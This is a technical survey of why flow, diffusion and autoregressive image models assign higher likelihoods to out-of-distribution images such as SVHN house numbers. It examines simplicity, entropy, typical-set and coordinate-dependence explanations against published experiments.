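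To find out why the textures scored so well, the researchers added noise to images from all three datasets and had the model reconstruct them. They tested steps 49, 98 and 147 out of 249, which are about 20%, 39% and 59% of the way to pure noise. The model often restored the textures accurately, although it had not been trained on that dataset. Accurate reconstruction means a low loss, which explains the textures' high scores. The researchers conclude that diffusion models, like flows, tend to rely on low-level correlations rather than content.

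This supports the idea that the likelihood depends on local predictability, and it distinguishes predictability from smoothness. A striped pattern can have many sharp edges, yet the visible stripes make the rest easy to fill in. However, ImageNet photographs also contain fabric, fur and bark, so the textures may not have been entirely new to the model. The reconstructions are also only examples, with no measurement of the error at different frequencies.

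The result is weaker evidence about high-frequency detail in the pixels themselves, because the compression step discards some of this detail before the diffusion model receives the image, and the loss measures errors on the compressed grid. What a diffusion model can detect depends on the representation it is trained on, as the success of Ding and colleagues with features from pre-trained networks also suggests.

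### Patterns left in the noise

If diffusion models treat fine detail as flows do, a trace of that detail might remain in the noise vector, which corresponds to a flow's latents. For images from the training distribution, a perfect model would produce a vector of independent standard Gaussian values. Bomatter and colleagues computed two statistics on the noise vectors of their flow-matching model. The first compares the distribution of the 3,072 values with a standard Gaussian. The second measures how unevenly the noise is spread across spatial frequencies. It is close to 1 for independent values and rises when some frequencies dominate.

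For the SVHN images with the most uneven spectrum, the noise contained checkerboard-like patterns. The images with the least Gaussian values had large areas of constant background that were still visible in the noise. The same was true of some CIFAR-10 images, so constant backgrounds in the noise are not a reliable sign of OOD data. Bomatter and colleagues think the UNet is a likely cause.

The checkerboards partly resemble the claimed clustering of shallow-scale latents near zero, because in both cases the model fails to turn the finest structure of an image into proper Gaussian noise. A fine checkerboard alternates from one pixel to the next, which is the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent.

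Latents near zero raise the latent term of the likelihood, but a checkerboard pattern does not affect it, because the term does not depend on how values are arranged. Shuffling the checkerboard's values into random positions would leave the term unchanged. The pattern shows that the image is unusual, but it cannot by itself explain a high likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues make the same general point when they describe the noise vectors of OOD images as atypical in ways that likelihood does not capture.

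The constant areas come closer to supporting the original claim. If their values in the noise were near zero, they would raise the latent term. Values far from zero would also make the distribution non-Gaussian, but they would lower the latent term. The limit of about 0.72 BPD calculated for flows applies here too, because the model uses a standard Gaussian density for the noise.

Heng and colleagues found less structure in the noise. They used models trained on ImageNet and on CelebA to map images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to noise. The noise looked approximately Gaussian even for datasets the models had never seen, although some of it retained visible features of the original image. Bomatter and colleagues contrast their own deterministic flow with stochastic diffusion models, but Heng and colleagues also used a deterministic mapping, so randomness does not explain the different findings.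 The findings more likely differ because Heng and colleagues judged the noise by eye, which can miss weak patterns that a statistic can detect. ImageNet is also much more varied than CIFAR-10, which may help a model map unfamiliar images to ordinary noise.

### Which mechanisms carry over

Like the likelihoods of flows, those of diffusion models depend on local predictability. The bound shows how this dependence can arise without coupling layers, and the experiments with blur, noise and textures are all consistent with it. Flows and diffusion models also have nearly identical AUROCs on colour images, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could equally be in the images themselves.

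The specific mechanisms that Kirichenko and colleagues found in coupling layers do not carry over to diffusion models. A diffusion network receives every pixel of the noisy image at once, so it does not predict a masked half from a visible half, and it has no coupling layers that could co-adapt.

The multi-scale account applies to diffusion models only by analogy. Low noise levels correspond roughly to the first level of a multi-scale flow, since both deal mainly with fine detail. But a low noise level is a stage in processing the whole image, not a separate group of latents, and it has no latent term of its own that values near zero could inflate.

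In Kamkari and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model's own samples also score low, and the effect is even stronger than in flows. Images generated by the CIFAR-10 diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.000 against both SVHN and CelebA, compared with 0.014 and 0.239 for the flow. All twelve pairs of greyscale datasets also had 0.000, including FashionMNIST against Omniglot, where real clothing images had 0.952. These results are a further problem for the claim about shallow-scale latents, which Kamkari and colleagues suggested as a reason for the low scores in flows. The latents may contribute to the effect in flows, but diffusion models produce it without them. Kamkari and colleagues leave its cause in diffusion models as an open question, and point out that Goodier and Campbell's evidence doesn't adequately address it either.

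## The simplicity account: variance, complexity and entropy

Flows, diffusion models and PixelCNNs all show the reversal on SVHN, so its cause could lie in the images themselves. According to the simplicity account, simple images get a high likelihood whatever the network. Researchers have measured simplicity by pixel variance, compressed file size and entropy. These measures often agree, and the cases where they differ help show which image properties the likelihood depends on.

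### Variance in a constant-volume flow

SVHN kept its advantage in the constant-volume Glow, where only the latent term differs between images. Nalisnick and colleagues explained this with an approximate calculation. They replaced the log-density by a quadratic curve around one image x₀, which for a single variable gives:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + slope · (x − x₀) + ½ · curvature · (x − x₀)²

Now average this over each of two datasets and subtract. The constant cancels. If the datasets have the same mean, and x₀ is that mean, the slope terms vanish as well:

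average log p over OOD data − average log p over training data ≈ ½ · curvature · (OOD variance − training variance)

Log-density curves downward near a peak, so if two datasets are both centered there, the one with less variance has the higher average log-density. For example, the log-density of a standard Gaussian is −x²/2 plus a constant. For data with mean zero, the −x²/2 term averages −0.5 if the variance is 1 and −0.4 if the variance is 0.8.

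For the 3,072 variables of a colour image, the curvature is a large matrix. In the constant-volume Glow, with Gaussian latents of variance σ², the researchers simplified the result to a sum over the three colour channels:

average log p over SVHN − average log p over CIFAR-10 ≈ 1/(2σ²) · Σ α² · (CIFAR-10 variance − SVHN variance)

The factor α for each channel depends only on the weights of the steps that mix the channels. The variances, summed over a channel's 1,024 pixel positions with values scaled from 0 to 1, are:

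| Channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| Green | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| Blue | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 |

In the red channel, these sums correspond to standard deviations of about 56 grey levels for SVHN and 63 for CIFAR-10.

All three differences are positive and α² can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights. This fits the finding that the gap remained after retraining from new starting points and after longer training. The formula predicts the same order when the flow trains on SVHN, which fits the one-way effect. Among the colour datasets, ImageNet has the largest variance, and a Glow trained on ImageNet did give its test images a lower likelihood than the CIFAR datasets and SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller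 variance.

They called the approximation crude. A quadratic curve is reliable only close to x₀, which here is an average image, a nearly featureless blur unlike any real image. The means also differ by almost 38 grey levels at some pixel positions, more than half a standard deviation, so the slope terms may not vanish.

A more serious limit is that the derivation assumes pixel values vary independently and ignores how a coupling layer computes its shifts from other pixels. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters with a test set of images that each have a single, randomly chosen colour. By the same measure, the set's variance is about 85 per channel, well above CIFAR-10's, so the formula predicts a lower likelihood. But under both Glow and PixelCNN++, these images had the highest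 average likelihood of all the datasets. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the ordinary Glow used here, but the result is the opposite of what it predicts.

Variance can still explain the result if we measure it separately for coarse and fine content. Suppose that in the training photographs the average of two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, and their difference has one of 6. A Gaussian model fitted to these photographs divides the variance of each quantity in the test images by its variance in the training images. Removing a given amount of variance from the difference therefore raises the log-density 100 times as much as removing it from the average. Single-colour images vary widely in their averages but not at all in their differences, so the model assigns them very high likelihood. This version of the variance argument is hard to distinguish from the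 local-detail account.

### Changing the contrast

If low variance raises the likelihood, reducing an image's variance should raise it too. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by "graying" images, moving every pixel value towards mid-grey (128). The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. However, graying also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the local-detail account predicts the same result.

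In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The distribution of their likelihoods coincided with that of CIFAR-10, so neither high nor low likelihood could be used to separate the two datasets, even though the SVHN images still showed digits. The researchers could produce such a match for almost every pair of datasets they tried.

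Matching CIFAR-10's likelihood required doubling SVHN's contrast. If likelihood depended on the variance of single pixels, an increase of 6% to 13%, depending on the channel, would have been enough. Doubling the contrast also doubles the errors in predicting a pixel from its neighbours, which lowers the log-likelihood by 1 bit per pixel value in a flow that adapts its scale, and the original gap was about 1.08 bits. Both calculations are rough, partly because values that go beyond black or white are cut off, but the one based on prediction error is much closer to the observed result.

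### Compressed size

Unlike variance, the size of a compressed image file depends on how the pixels are arranged. The ideal measure of complexity would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the image, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Serrà and colleagues instead compressed each image with lossless image formats and used the file size, which is an upper limit on the complexity. They divided the size in bits by the number of pixel values to put it on the same scale as BPD.

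"Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models" compares the likelihoods that Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10 assign to a dozen datasets. Single-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST, which have large black backgrounds, and then SVHN. Tiny ImageNet and German traffic signs ranked near the bottom, and random noise ranked last. Across all the images, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for the CIFAR-10 models, depending on the model and file format. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78.

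A sample that ranges from blank images to pure noise will tend to produce a strong correlation between file size and likelihood. A harder test is whether file size alone reproduces the AUROCs of the likelihood. The table treats smaller PNG files as more in-distribution, just as a likelihood test treats higher likelihoods. A value below 0.5 therefore means the OOD images are usually simpler than CIFAR-10 images.

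| OOD images | Glow likelihood | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PNG size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.483 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.356 |

For SVHN, PNG file size performs about the same as either model's likelihood. Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could replace the likelihood with almost the same result. That does not hold for faces and traffic signs. Their files are usually smaller than those of CIFAR-10 images, but both models usually give them a lower likelihood. The likelihood must then reflect something besides PNG size, perhaps similarity to the training data or regularities in the images that PNG fails to exploit.

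In a controlled experiment, the researchers also averaged images of random noise in blocks of 2×2 up to 32×32 pixels, then enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood under Glow rose with every increase in block size. They attributed this to complexity, since only the block size changed. But averaging also lowers contrast. The standard deviation of the pixel values falls from about 74 grey levels to about 9 after averaging in 8×8 blocks and to about 2 in 32×32 blocks. Averaging made the images both simpler and lower in contrast, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

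To compensate for complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtract it:

S(x) = BPD of x under the model − compressed size of x in bits per pixel value

A higher S means that the image is more likely to be OOD. A compressor that stores an image in n bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2^−n, so S compares a general-purpose image model with the trained one. Suppose a photograph has a BPD of 3.4 and compresses to 4.6 bits per value, while a house number has a BPD of 2.4 and compresses to 2.9 bits per value. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its S is −0.5 and the photograph's is −1.2, so the house number is rated more likely to be OOD. With Glow and FLIF, the most effective of the three formats, the score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950.

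### How complexity changes the latent and volume terms

Compressed size predicts the likelihood of many images but doesn't explain how a flow comes to assign it. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024), Osada, Takahashi and Nishide proposed that flows map simple images to the dense regions of the latent space. They expressed this as an inequality:

(ε²/L²) · (1 − P) ≤ C₁ · exp(C(x))

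C(x) is the compressed size of the image in the JPEG2000 format, and C₁ is a constant. The other quantities describe a small region of latent space around the image's latent vector z. L is the most by which the flow stretches distances there, and P is the probability that a latent lies within a distance ε of z. The argument has three steps:

1. Latents in a small region decode to similar images of similar complexity.
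2. The more complex these images are, the more they differ from one another. In samples from a trained Glow, the mean squared difference grew roughly in proportion to exp(C(x)).
3. The flow can stretch these differences by at most a factor of L, which limits how far the latents can spread around z.

As an image becomes simpler, the right-hand side shrinks, so either L or P on the left must increase. A larger L allows a higher volume term. The researchers take a larger P to mean that z lies nearer the density peak, which raises the latent term.

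But the inequality gives only an upper limit. It doesn't determine which of the two terms rises, and if the left-hand side is already far below the limit, neither has to rise. The support for the hypothesis therefore comes from the experiments.

Osada and colleagues trained five flows on CIFAR-10: Glow, the constant-volume Glow, ResFlow, its predecessor iResNet, and IDF, which maps whole numbers to whole numbers and has a volume term of zero. They made CIFAR-10 photographs simpler by averaging blocks of pixels and more complex by adding noise. They also tested a second set of images, made by averaging noise as Serrà and colleagues did. In all ten combinations of flow and image set, simpler images had shorter latent vectors. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, simpler images also had a higher volume term. The altered photographs are the better evidence, because averaging small blocks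 of a photograph removes fine detail but keeps most of the contrast between large light and dark areas.

Complexity affected the latent term much less in the three flows with a variable volume term than in the two with a fixed one. This agrees with the earlier comparison of smooth sky and textured fur, where the gain moved to the latent term only when the scale was fixed.

The SVHN house numbers are a problem for the hypothesis. A latent vector drawn from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has a length close to √3,072, or 55.4. In the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the latent vectors of both CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN images had about this length. The latent term depends only on length, so it can't have given SVHN much of an advantage. In this flow, SVHN's higher likelihood, the best-known case of the reversal, therefore doesn't come from a denser region of latent space, although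 simplicity could still have raised it through the volume term.

Osada and colleagues explain the equal lengths as a coincidence. They argue that the flow tends to map unfamiliar images farther than 55.4 from the centre, that SVHN's simplicity brings its images closer, and that the two effects happen to cancel. They point out that the flow maps even simpler images, such as noise averaged in 32×32 blocks, closer to the centre. But they did not measure the two effects separately on SVHN. A flow that adapts its scale to the expected error would also give SVHN latents of normal length, without any coincidence.

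They also argue against the architecture as the cause, because the likelihood of PixelCNN++ varied with complexity in much the same way as that of the fixed-volume flows.

### Entropy and divergence

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) gives the most general version of the simplicity account. This version does not refer to any particular architecture, and it uses the entropy of a whole dataset instead of the complexity of a single image.

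Let p be the model's density, q the density of the training source, and r the density of some other source. To find the average log-likelihood of images from r, add and subtract log r(x):

average of log p(x) = average of log r(x) − average of [log r(x) − log p(x)]

The first average on the right is minus the entropy of r, and the second is the KL divergence from r to p:

average log p over images from r = −H(r) − KL(r, p)

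In terms of compression, H(r) is the number of bits that the best possible code for r would need on average, and KL(r, p) is the number of extra bits needed because the code is based on p. The same formula holds for the training source, so the OOD images have the higher average log-likelihood when:

H(q) − H(r) > KL(r, p) − KL(q, p)

A perfect model of the training source has KL(q, p) = 0, but the inequality can still hold if the other source has much lower entropy.

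Suppose, for example, that the training data come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model has learned exactly that distribution. The OOD data come from a Gaussian with the same mean and half the spread.

| Bits per dimension | Training data | Data with half the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| KL divergence to the model | 0 | 0.46 |
| BPD under the model | 2.05 | 1.51 |

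Halving the spread lowers the entropy by 1 bit per dimension, but the mismatch with the model adds back only 0.46 bits. The perfect model therefore assigns the narrower data a higher likelihood, by 0.54 BPD or about 1,660 bits per sample, even though it would almost never generate such a sample.

OOD images can have a higher average log-likelihood even if most of them don't score higher individually. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average, to bound how often an OOD image scores higher. If the log-likelihood difference between a random OOD image and a random in-distribution image has a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the OOD image scores higher in at least a fraction 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. In the Gaussian example, μ is 1,152 nats and σ is about 40, so the narrower data score higher in more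 than 99.8% of pairs.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure entropy and KL divergence separately for real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. But figures that Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 allow a rough estimate. SVHN's BPD was 0.332 higher under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 than under the one trained on SVHN. SVHN's entropy is the same under both models, so the difference must come entirely from the KL divergence. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the likelihood of SVHN's house numbers by at least 1,020 bits per image.

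The entropy gap appears to be much larger. Under its own Glow, CIFAR-10 had a BPD of 3.464 and SVHN had 2.057, a difference of 1.407. If the two flows fit their datasets equally well, this is the difference in entropy. Subtracting the 0.332 leaves 1.075 BPD, SVHN's advantage under the CIFAR-10 flow. If Glow fits CIFAR-10 less well, as seems plausible for the more varied dataset, the entropy gap is smaller and the poorer fit accounts for the rest of the 1.407.

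The decomposition also suggests why corrections such as S can work. On average, subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model cancels H(r) exactly, leaving only the two KL divergences.

### Raising entropy with noise

Because the KL divergence is never negative, no model can give data from a distribution r an average log-likelihood above −H(r), where H(r) is the entropy of r. A high-entropy dataset must therefore have a low average log-likelihood. Kim and Yoon used this in 2026 to undo the reversal in which out-of-distribution images get higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones.

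Their first theorem concerns OOD images with added Gaussian noise of variance σ². In d dimensions, the average log-likelihood of the in-distribution images exceeds that of the noisy images by at least:

(d/2) · log(exp(2H(r)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(q) − KL(q, p)

The first part is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy images. This bound grows without limit as the noise increases, so strong enough noise always gives the in-distribution images the higher likelihood.

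In the 2018 results, CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.464 BPD under Glow. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 grey levels has slightly more entropy, 3.48 bits per pixel value. A noisy image set has at least as much entropy as the noise alone, so house numbers with this much noise must have a lower average log-likelihood than CIFAR-10. In Kim and Yoon's experiment with noisy SVHN images, the AUROC approached 1 at nearly the same noise level, about 2.5 grey levels. This agreement supports the theorem, which explains why noisy images score low but not why clean ones score high.

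A working detector doesn't know which images are OOD, so it can't add noise to those alone. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), chooses the amount of noise by similarity to the training data:

1. A classification network pre-trained on ImageNet converts every training image to a feature vector, and the detector stores these vectors.
2. For a test image, the detector finds the highest cosine similarity, λ, between its feature vector and the stored ones.
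3. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 · (1 − λ), where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
4. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy image, which serves as the score.

An image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise of about 10 grey levels, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives about 41. A second theorem shows that the guaranteed gap widens as the noise on OOD images grows relative to the noise on in-distribution images.

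Kim and Yoon tested ten pairs of datasets with ResFlow. Likelihood alone already had an AUROC above 0.97 for four pairs, and the table shows the other six. In the noise-only version, the flow receives only the noise (with 0.1 in place of 0.4). The last column uses λ as the score, without a flow.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
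| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM corrects the ranking in the three reversed pairs, and it still does so when the flow is given only noise. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not image content, determines the order of the likelihoods.

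The noise-only result is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The strength of the noise depends on λ, which already separates the datasets almost perfectly. A flow assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise, so its score mostly recovers λ, and the AUROCs stay within 0.01 of those for λ alone. The experiment confirms that likelihood responds strongly to the amount of noise, but it doesn't test why a clean house number scores above a clean photograph. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM outperforms λ, and they treat raw likelihood on the same flow as the proper comparison.

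Three further theorems give conditions under which the noise-only version produces a larger average gap than SPEM. The condition for an advantage in the entropy part is very strict for these datasets. With the 2018 variances and BPD, the noise for SVHN would have to be more than 20 times as strong as the noise for CIFAR-10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the noise-only version may succeed without meeting it. For models whose log-density changes smoothly, another theorem guarantees an advantage in the whole gap if the OOD images originally scored higher and the noise is weak enough. Leaving out the images helps in that case because they shift the ranking in the wrong direction.

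Kim and Yoon also report a result that entropy does not explain. They trained Glow models on several datasets and used pure Gaussian noise of increasing strength as the OOD data. The CelebA model began to detect the noise at about the same low strength as the SVHN model, and at a lower strength than the CIFAR-10 model. According to Kim and Yoon, CelebA and CIFAR-10 have comparable entropy, so the two models should have behaved similarly. They attribute the difference to the KL divergence between the noise and the model, which their theorems do not control.

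### When the images do not overlap

The entropy of the OOD images limits how high their average log-likelihood can be, so low entropy makes a high average possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the training source never produces anything like the OOD images, a perfect model gives them a density of zero. KL(r, p) is then infinite, and the average log-likelihood is minus infinity, however simple the images are. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this objection and accept that imperfect fit may be part of the cause, since trained models give house numbers a high density instead of almost none.

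The Gaussian example avoids the problem because its two distributions overlap completely, with the narrower one at the density peak of the other. The distributions of photographs and house-number images may not overlap at all, since even a photograph of a truck with a number on it is not a close-up of a house number.

Very little overlap would be enough, however, as in the earlier mixture with one part in a million of an SVHN model. If SVHN-like images made up a share ε of what the CIFAR-10 source produces, their rarity would lower their log-likelihood under a perfect model by at most log₂(1/ε) bits. With an entropy gap of 1.4 BPD, or about 4,300 bits per image, they would still have the higher average likelihood unless ε were below roughly one in 10^1,300.

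CIFAR-10's 60,000 images are too few to distinguish an ε of zero from an ε of one in a billion. Yet a perfect model would rank house numbers last if ε were zero and above the photographs if it were one in a billion. Which of these rankings a trained network comes closer to depends on its inductive bias, which entropy does not determine.

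## The probability-mass account: typical sets, coordinates and dimension

If one image in a billion from the CIFAR-10 source were a house number, a perfect model could give house numbers a higher density than photographs and still almost never generate one. House numbers would then occupy a region so small that even a high density added up to almost no probability. This would explain why models assign OOD images high likelihood but almost never generate them. The explanation still needs evidence that the OOD images in the experiments occupy such a region, and an account of how they come to do so.

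### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

In the standard Gaussian that most flows use for their latents, density is highest at the origin, where every latent is zero, but practically all the probability lies far from that point. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squared latents, each averaging 1, so the length is about √3,072, or 55.4. Squares above and below the average mostly offset each other, so the length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, and practically every sample has a length between 52 and 59.

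The density at the origin exceeds the density at radius 55.4 by 1,536 nats, a factor of about 10^667. Volume more than makes up for this. A thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r^3,071, so a shell with twice the radius has 2^3,071 times the volume. The probability of a shell is therefore proportional to

r^3,071 · exp(−r²/2)

which has its maximum at r = √3,071, again about 55.4. The chance that a sample lands within half this distance of the origin is less than one in 10^424.

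Information theorists call the region that holds nearly all of a distribution's samples its typical set. A point x belongs to it if its negative log-density is close to the average over samples, which is the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the left-hand side equals half the difference between the squared length of x and d, so the typical set is a thin shell of radius about √d. The origin has the highest density but lies outside the set.

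In 2018, Choi and colleagues used this to detect out-of-distribution images with Glow. They scored each image by the distance between its latent vector and the sphere of radius 55.4. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Likelihood | Distance to the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.075 | 0.744 |
| CelebA | 0.756 | 0.229 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 0.938 | 0.123 |

The distance test detected many house numbers but failed on the other two datasets, whose latents usually lay closer to the sphere than those of CIFAR-10 test images. Even the training distribution's latents were off the sphere on average. The average latent lengths for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. The ensemble score of Choi and colleagues did far better on all three datasets, so they concluded that it was premature to name typicality as the sole cause of the reversal. In *Detecting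 Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce the ensemble's results, which weakens that conclusion.

### A test for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that typicality does explain the high scores. They pointed out that their FashionMNIST model never generated the all-black images that scored highest. Their test uses the whole likelihood instead of the latents alone, so it also works for models without a Gaussian latent space. It judges a batch of M images at a time:

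1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images. This serves as the estimate of H.
2. Draw many random batches of M images, with replacement, from images held out of training. Record how far each batch's average lies from H.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Flag a new batch as OOD if its average lies farther from H than the threshold, on either side.

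An ordinary likelihood test flags only low values, but this one also flags values that are too high. The table shows the fraction of batches it flagged with Glow.

| Glow trained on | Batches from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
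| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With batches of ten images, the test recognises house numbers every time, but with batches of two it misses more than half of the batches. Averaging over M images narrows the random spread by a factor of √M, which makes even a modest shift between two datasets visible. A system that must accept or reject each image as it arrives can't average in this way.

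Step 1 also complicates the interpretation. Strictly, a model's typical set is the region where its own samples fall, so one would estimate H by generating images and averaging their negative log-likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, and detection was markedly worse. Later work found that generated images score well below real ones, which suggests an explanation. If the model's samples set H, real test images would themselves count as atypical. In practice, the test measures whether a batch scores like the training images.

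Diffusion models give a clearer example of images with high density but very little probability. In 2024, Karczewski and colleagues used a modified sampler to produce such images, which were blank or blurry. Other researchers had argued that a popular sampling method succeeds because it avoids images with very low likelihood. Karczewski and colleagues argue that diffusion samplers also avoid images with very high likelihood.

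### Foreign images at the typical radius

The typical set contains nearly all the samples, but it also contains points that look nothing like samples. A latent vector of 3,072 ones has length √3,072, so it lies in the middle of the Gaussian's typical set, as does a checkerboard of 1s and −1s. Checking a vector's length constrains only that one number, so the vector can still point in any direction.

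This problem also occurs with real images. In one Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the latents of SVHN house numbers had about the typical length. A version of Nalisnick and colleagues' test that checks only the distance to the sphere flagged just 35% of SVHN batches, even with 25 images in each. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged no MNIST batches. The full test succeeded in both cases because it includes the volume term, which differs between the datasets.

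The full test also fails when the complete likelihoods of the two datasets coincide. Under a Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value, and the CIFAR-10 average was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave similar likelihoods to FashionMNIST and NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size. The failure depends on the model as well as the images, since the test flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches of only two images when a variational autoencoder replaced the PixelCNN.

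Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that such coincidences arise because a simple but very unfamiliar dataset can have the same sum of entropy and divergence from the model as the training data. The test accounts only for the training data's entropy. Doubling the contrast of SVHN images, which gave them the likelihoods of CIFAR-10, would defeat this test too.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also tests whole batches, but it compares the likelihoods at every node of a probabilistic circuit, instead of only the final likelihood, to keep more information than a single number.

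Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no test can avoid this kind of failure for every possible source of OOD data. In one example, they move each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian around its circle of equal density until it reaches a fixed diagonal line. The samples now lie on a line instead of filling the plane, but each has the same density under the Gaussian as before, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish the two sets.

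They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is not typical, because there are about 2.4 × 10^23 sequences with 75 heads and together they are far more likely to occur. But we could replace one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so the reasoning about small, probable sets gives no reason to prefer the original.

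This is a good objection to typicality as a definition of OOD, but it doesn't affect the simpler observation that points of high density can be too few for a model ever to generate them. For the hypothesis to explain the reversal, though, house numbers must also have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, or the model must have assigned them that density by mistake.

### Density depends on the coordinates

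Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is unreliable for detecting anomalies, even in one dimension and with a perfect model. Under the change-of-variables rule that flows use, replacing each value x with f(x), for an invertible function f, divides the density by |f′(x)|.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and take two points, A at x = 0.1 and B at x = 0.9. The table shows the same data in three coordinates.

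| Coordinate | Density at A | Density at B | Point a density threshold would flag first |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | A |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | B |

The density ranking changes between the three coordinates, but they all carry the same information, and the chance of falling between A and the point at x = 0.2 is 3% in each.

The coordinate x² makes the density constant because it replaces each value with the share of the data that lies below it. With many variables, we can do the same one variable at a time, using the share that lies below each value given the values of the earlier variables. This spreads the data evenly over a cube, where the density is 1 everywhere, so a density threshold can't distinguish between points and a typicality test accepts all of them.

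Le Lan and Dinh go further and show that changing just one coordinate can produce almost any ranking of images by density. They take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, keep the first 3,071 numbers of an image, and replace the last with an integral of p/s. The density in the new coordinates then equals s. Another construction swaps the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Even a flow that maps the training data perfectly to a standard Gaussian can therefore place either of two images nearer the centre.

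Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values are also the product of many choices. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to particular reference photographs, software adjusts the dynamic range, and the makers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN shrank the originals. This answers the objection that nobody would score images in the contrived coordinates above, since cameras record pixel values, screens display them, and all the experiments on the reversal use them.

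Their own counterexample uses ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a region of 10×10×10 colour levels. About one in a thousand is white, within a region of a single level per colour. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but the two groups have equal density because the black pixels, though about 1,000 times as common, are spread over 1,000 times the volume. Another one in 10,000 pixels is a very dark grey that a person could barely tell from black, and a density threshold flags only these grey pixels.

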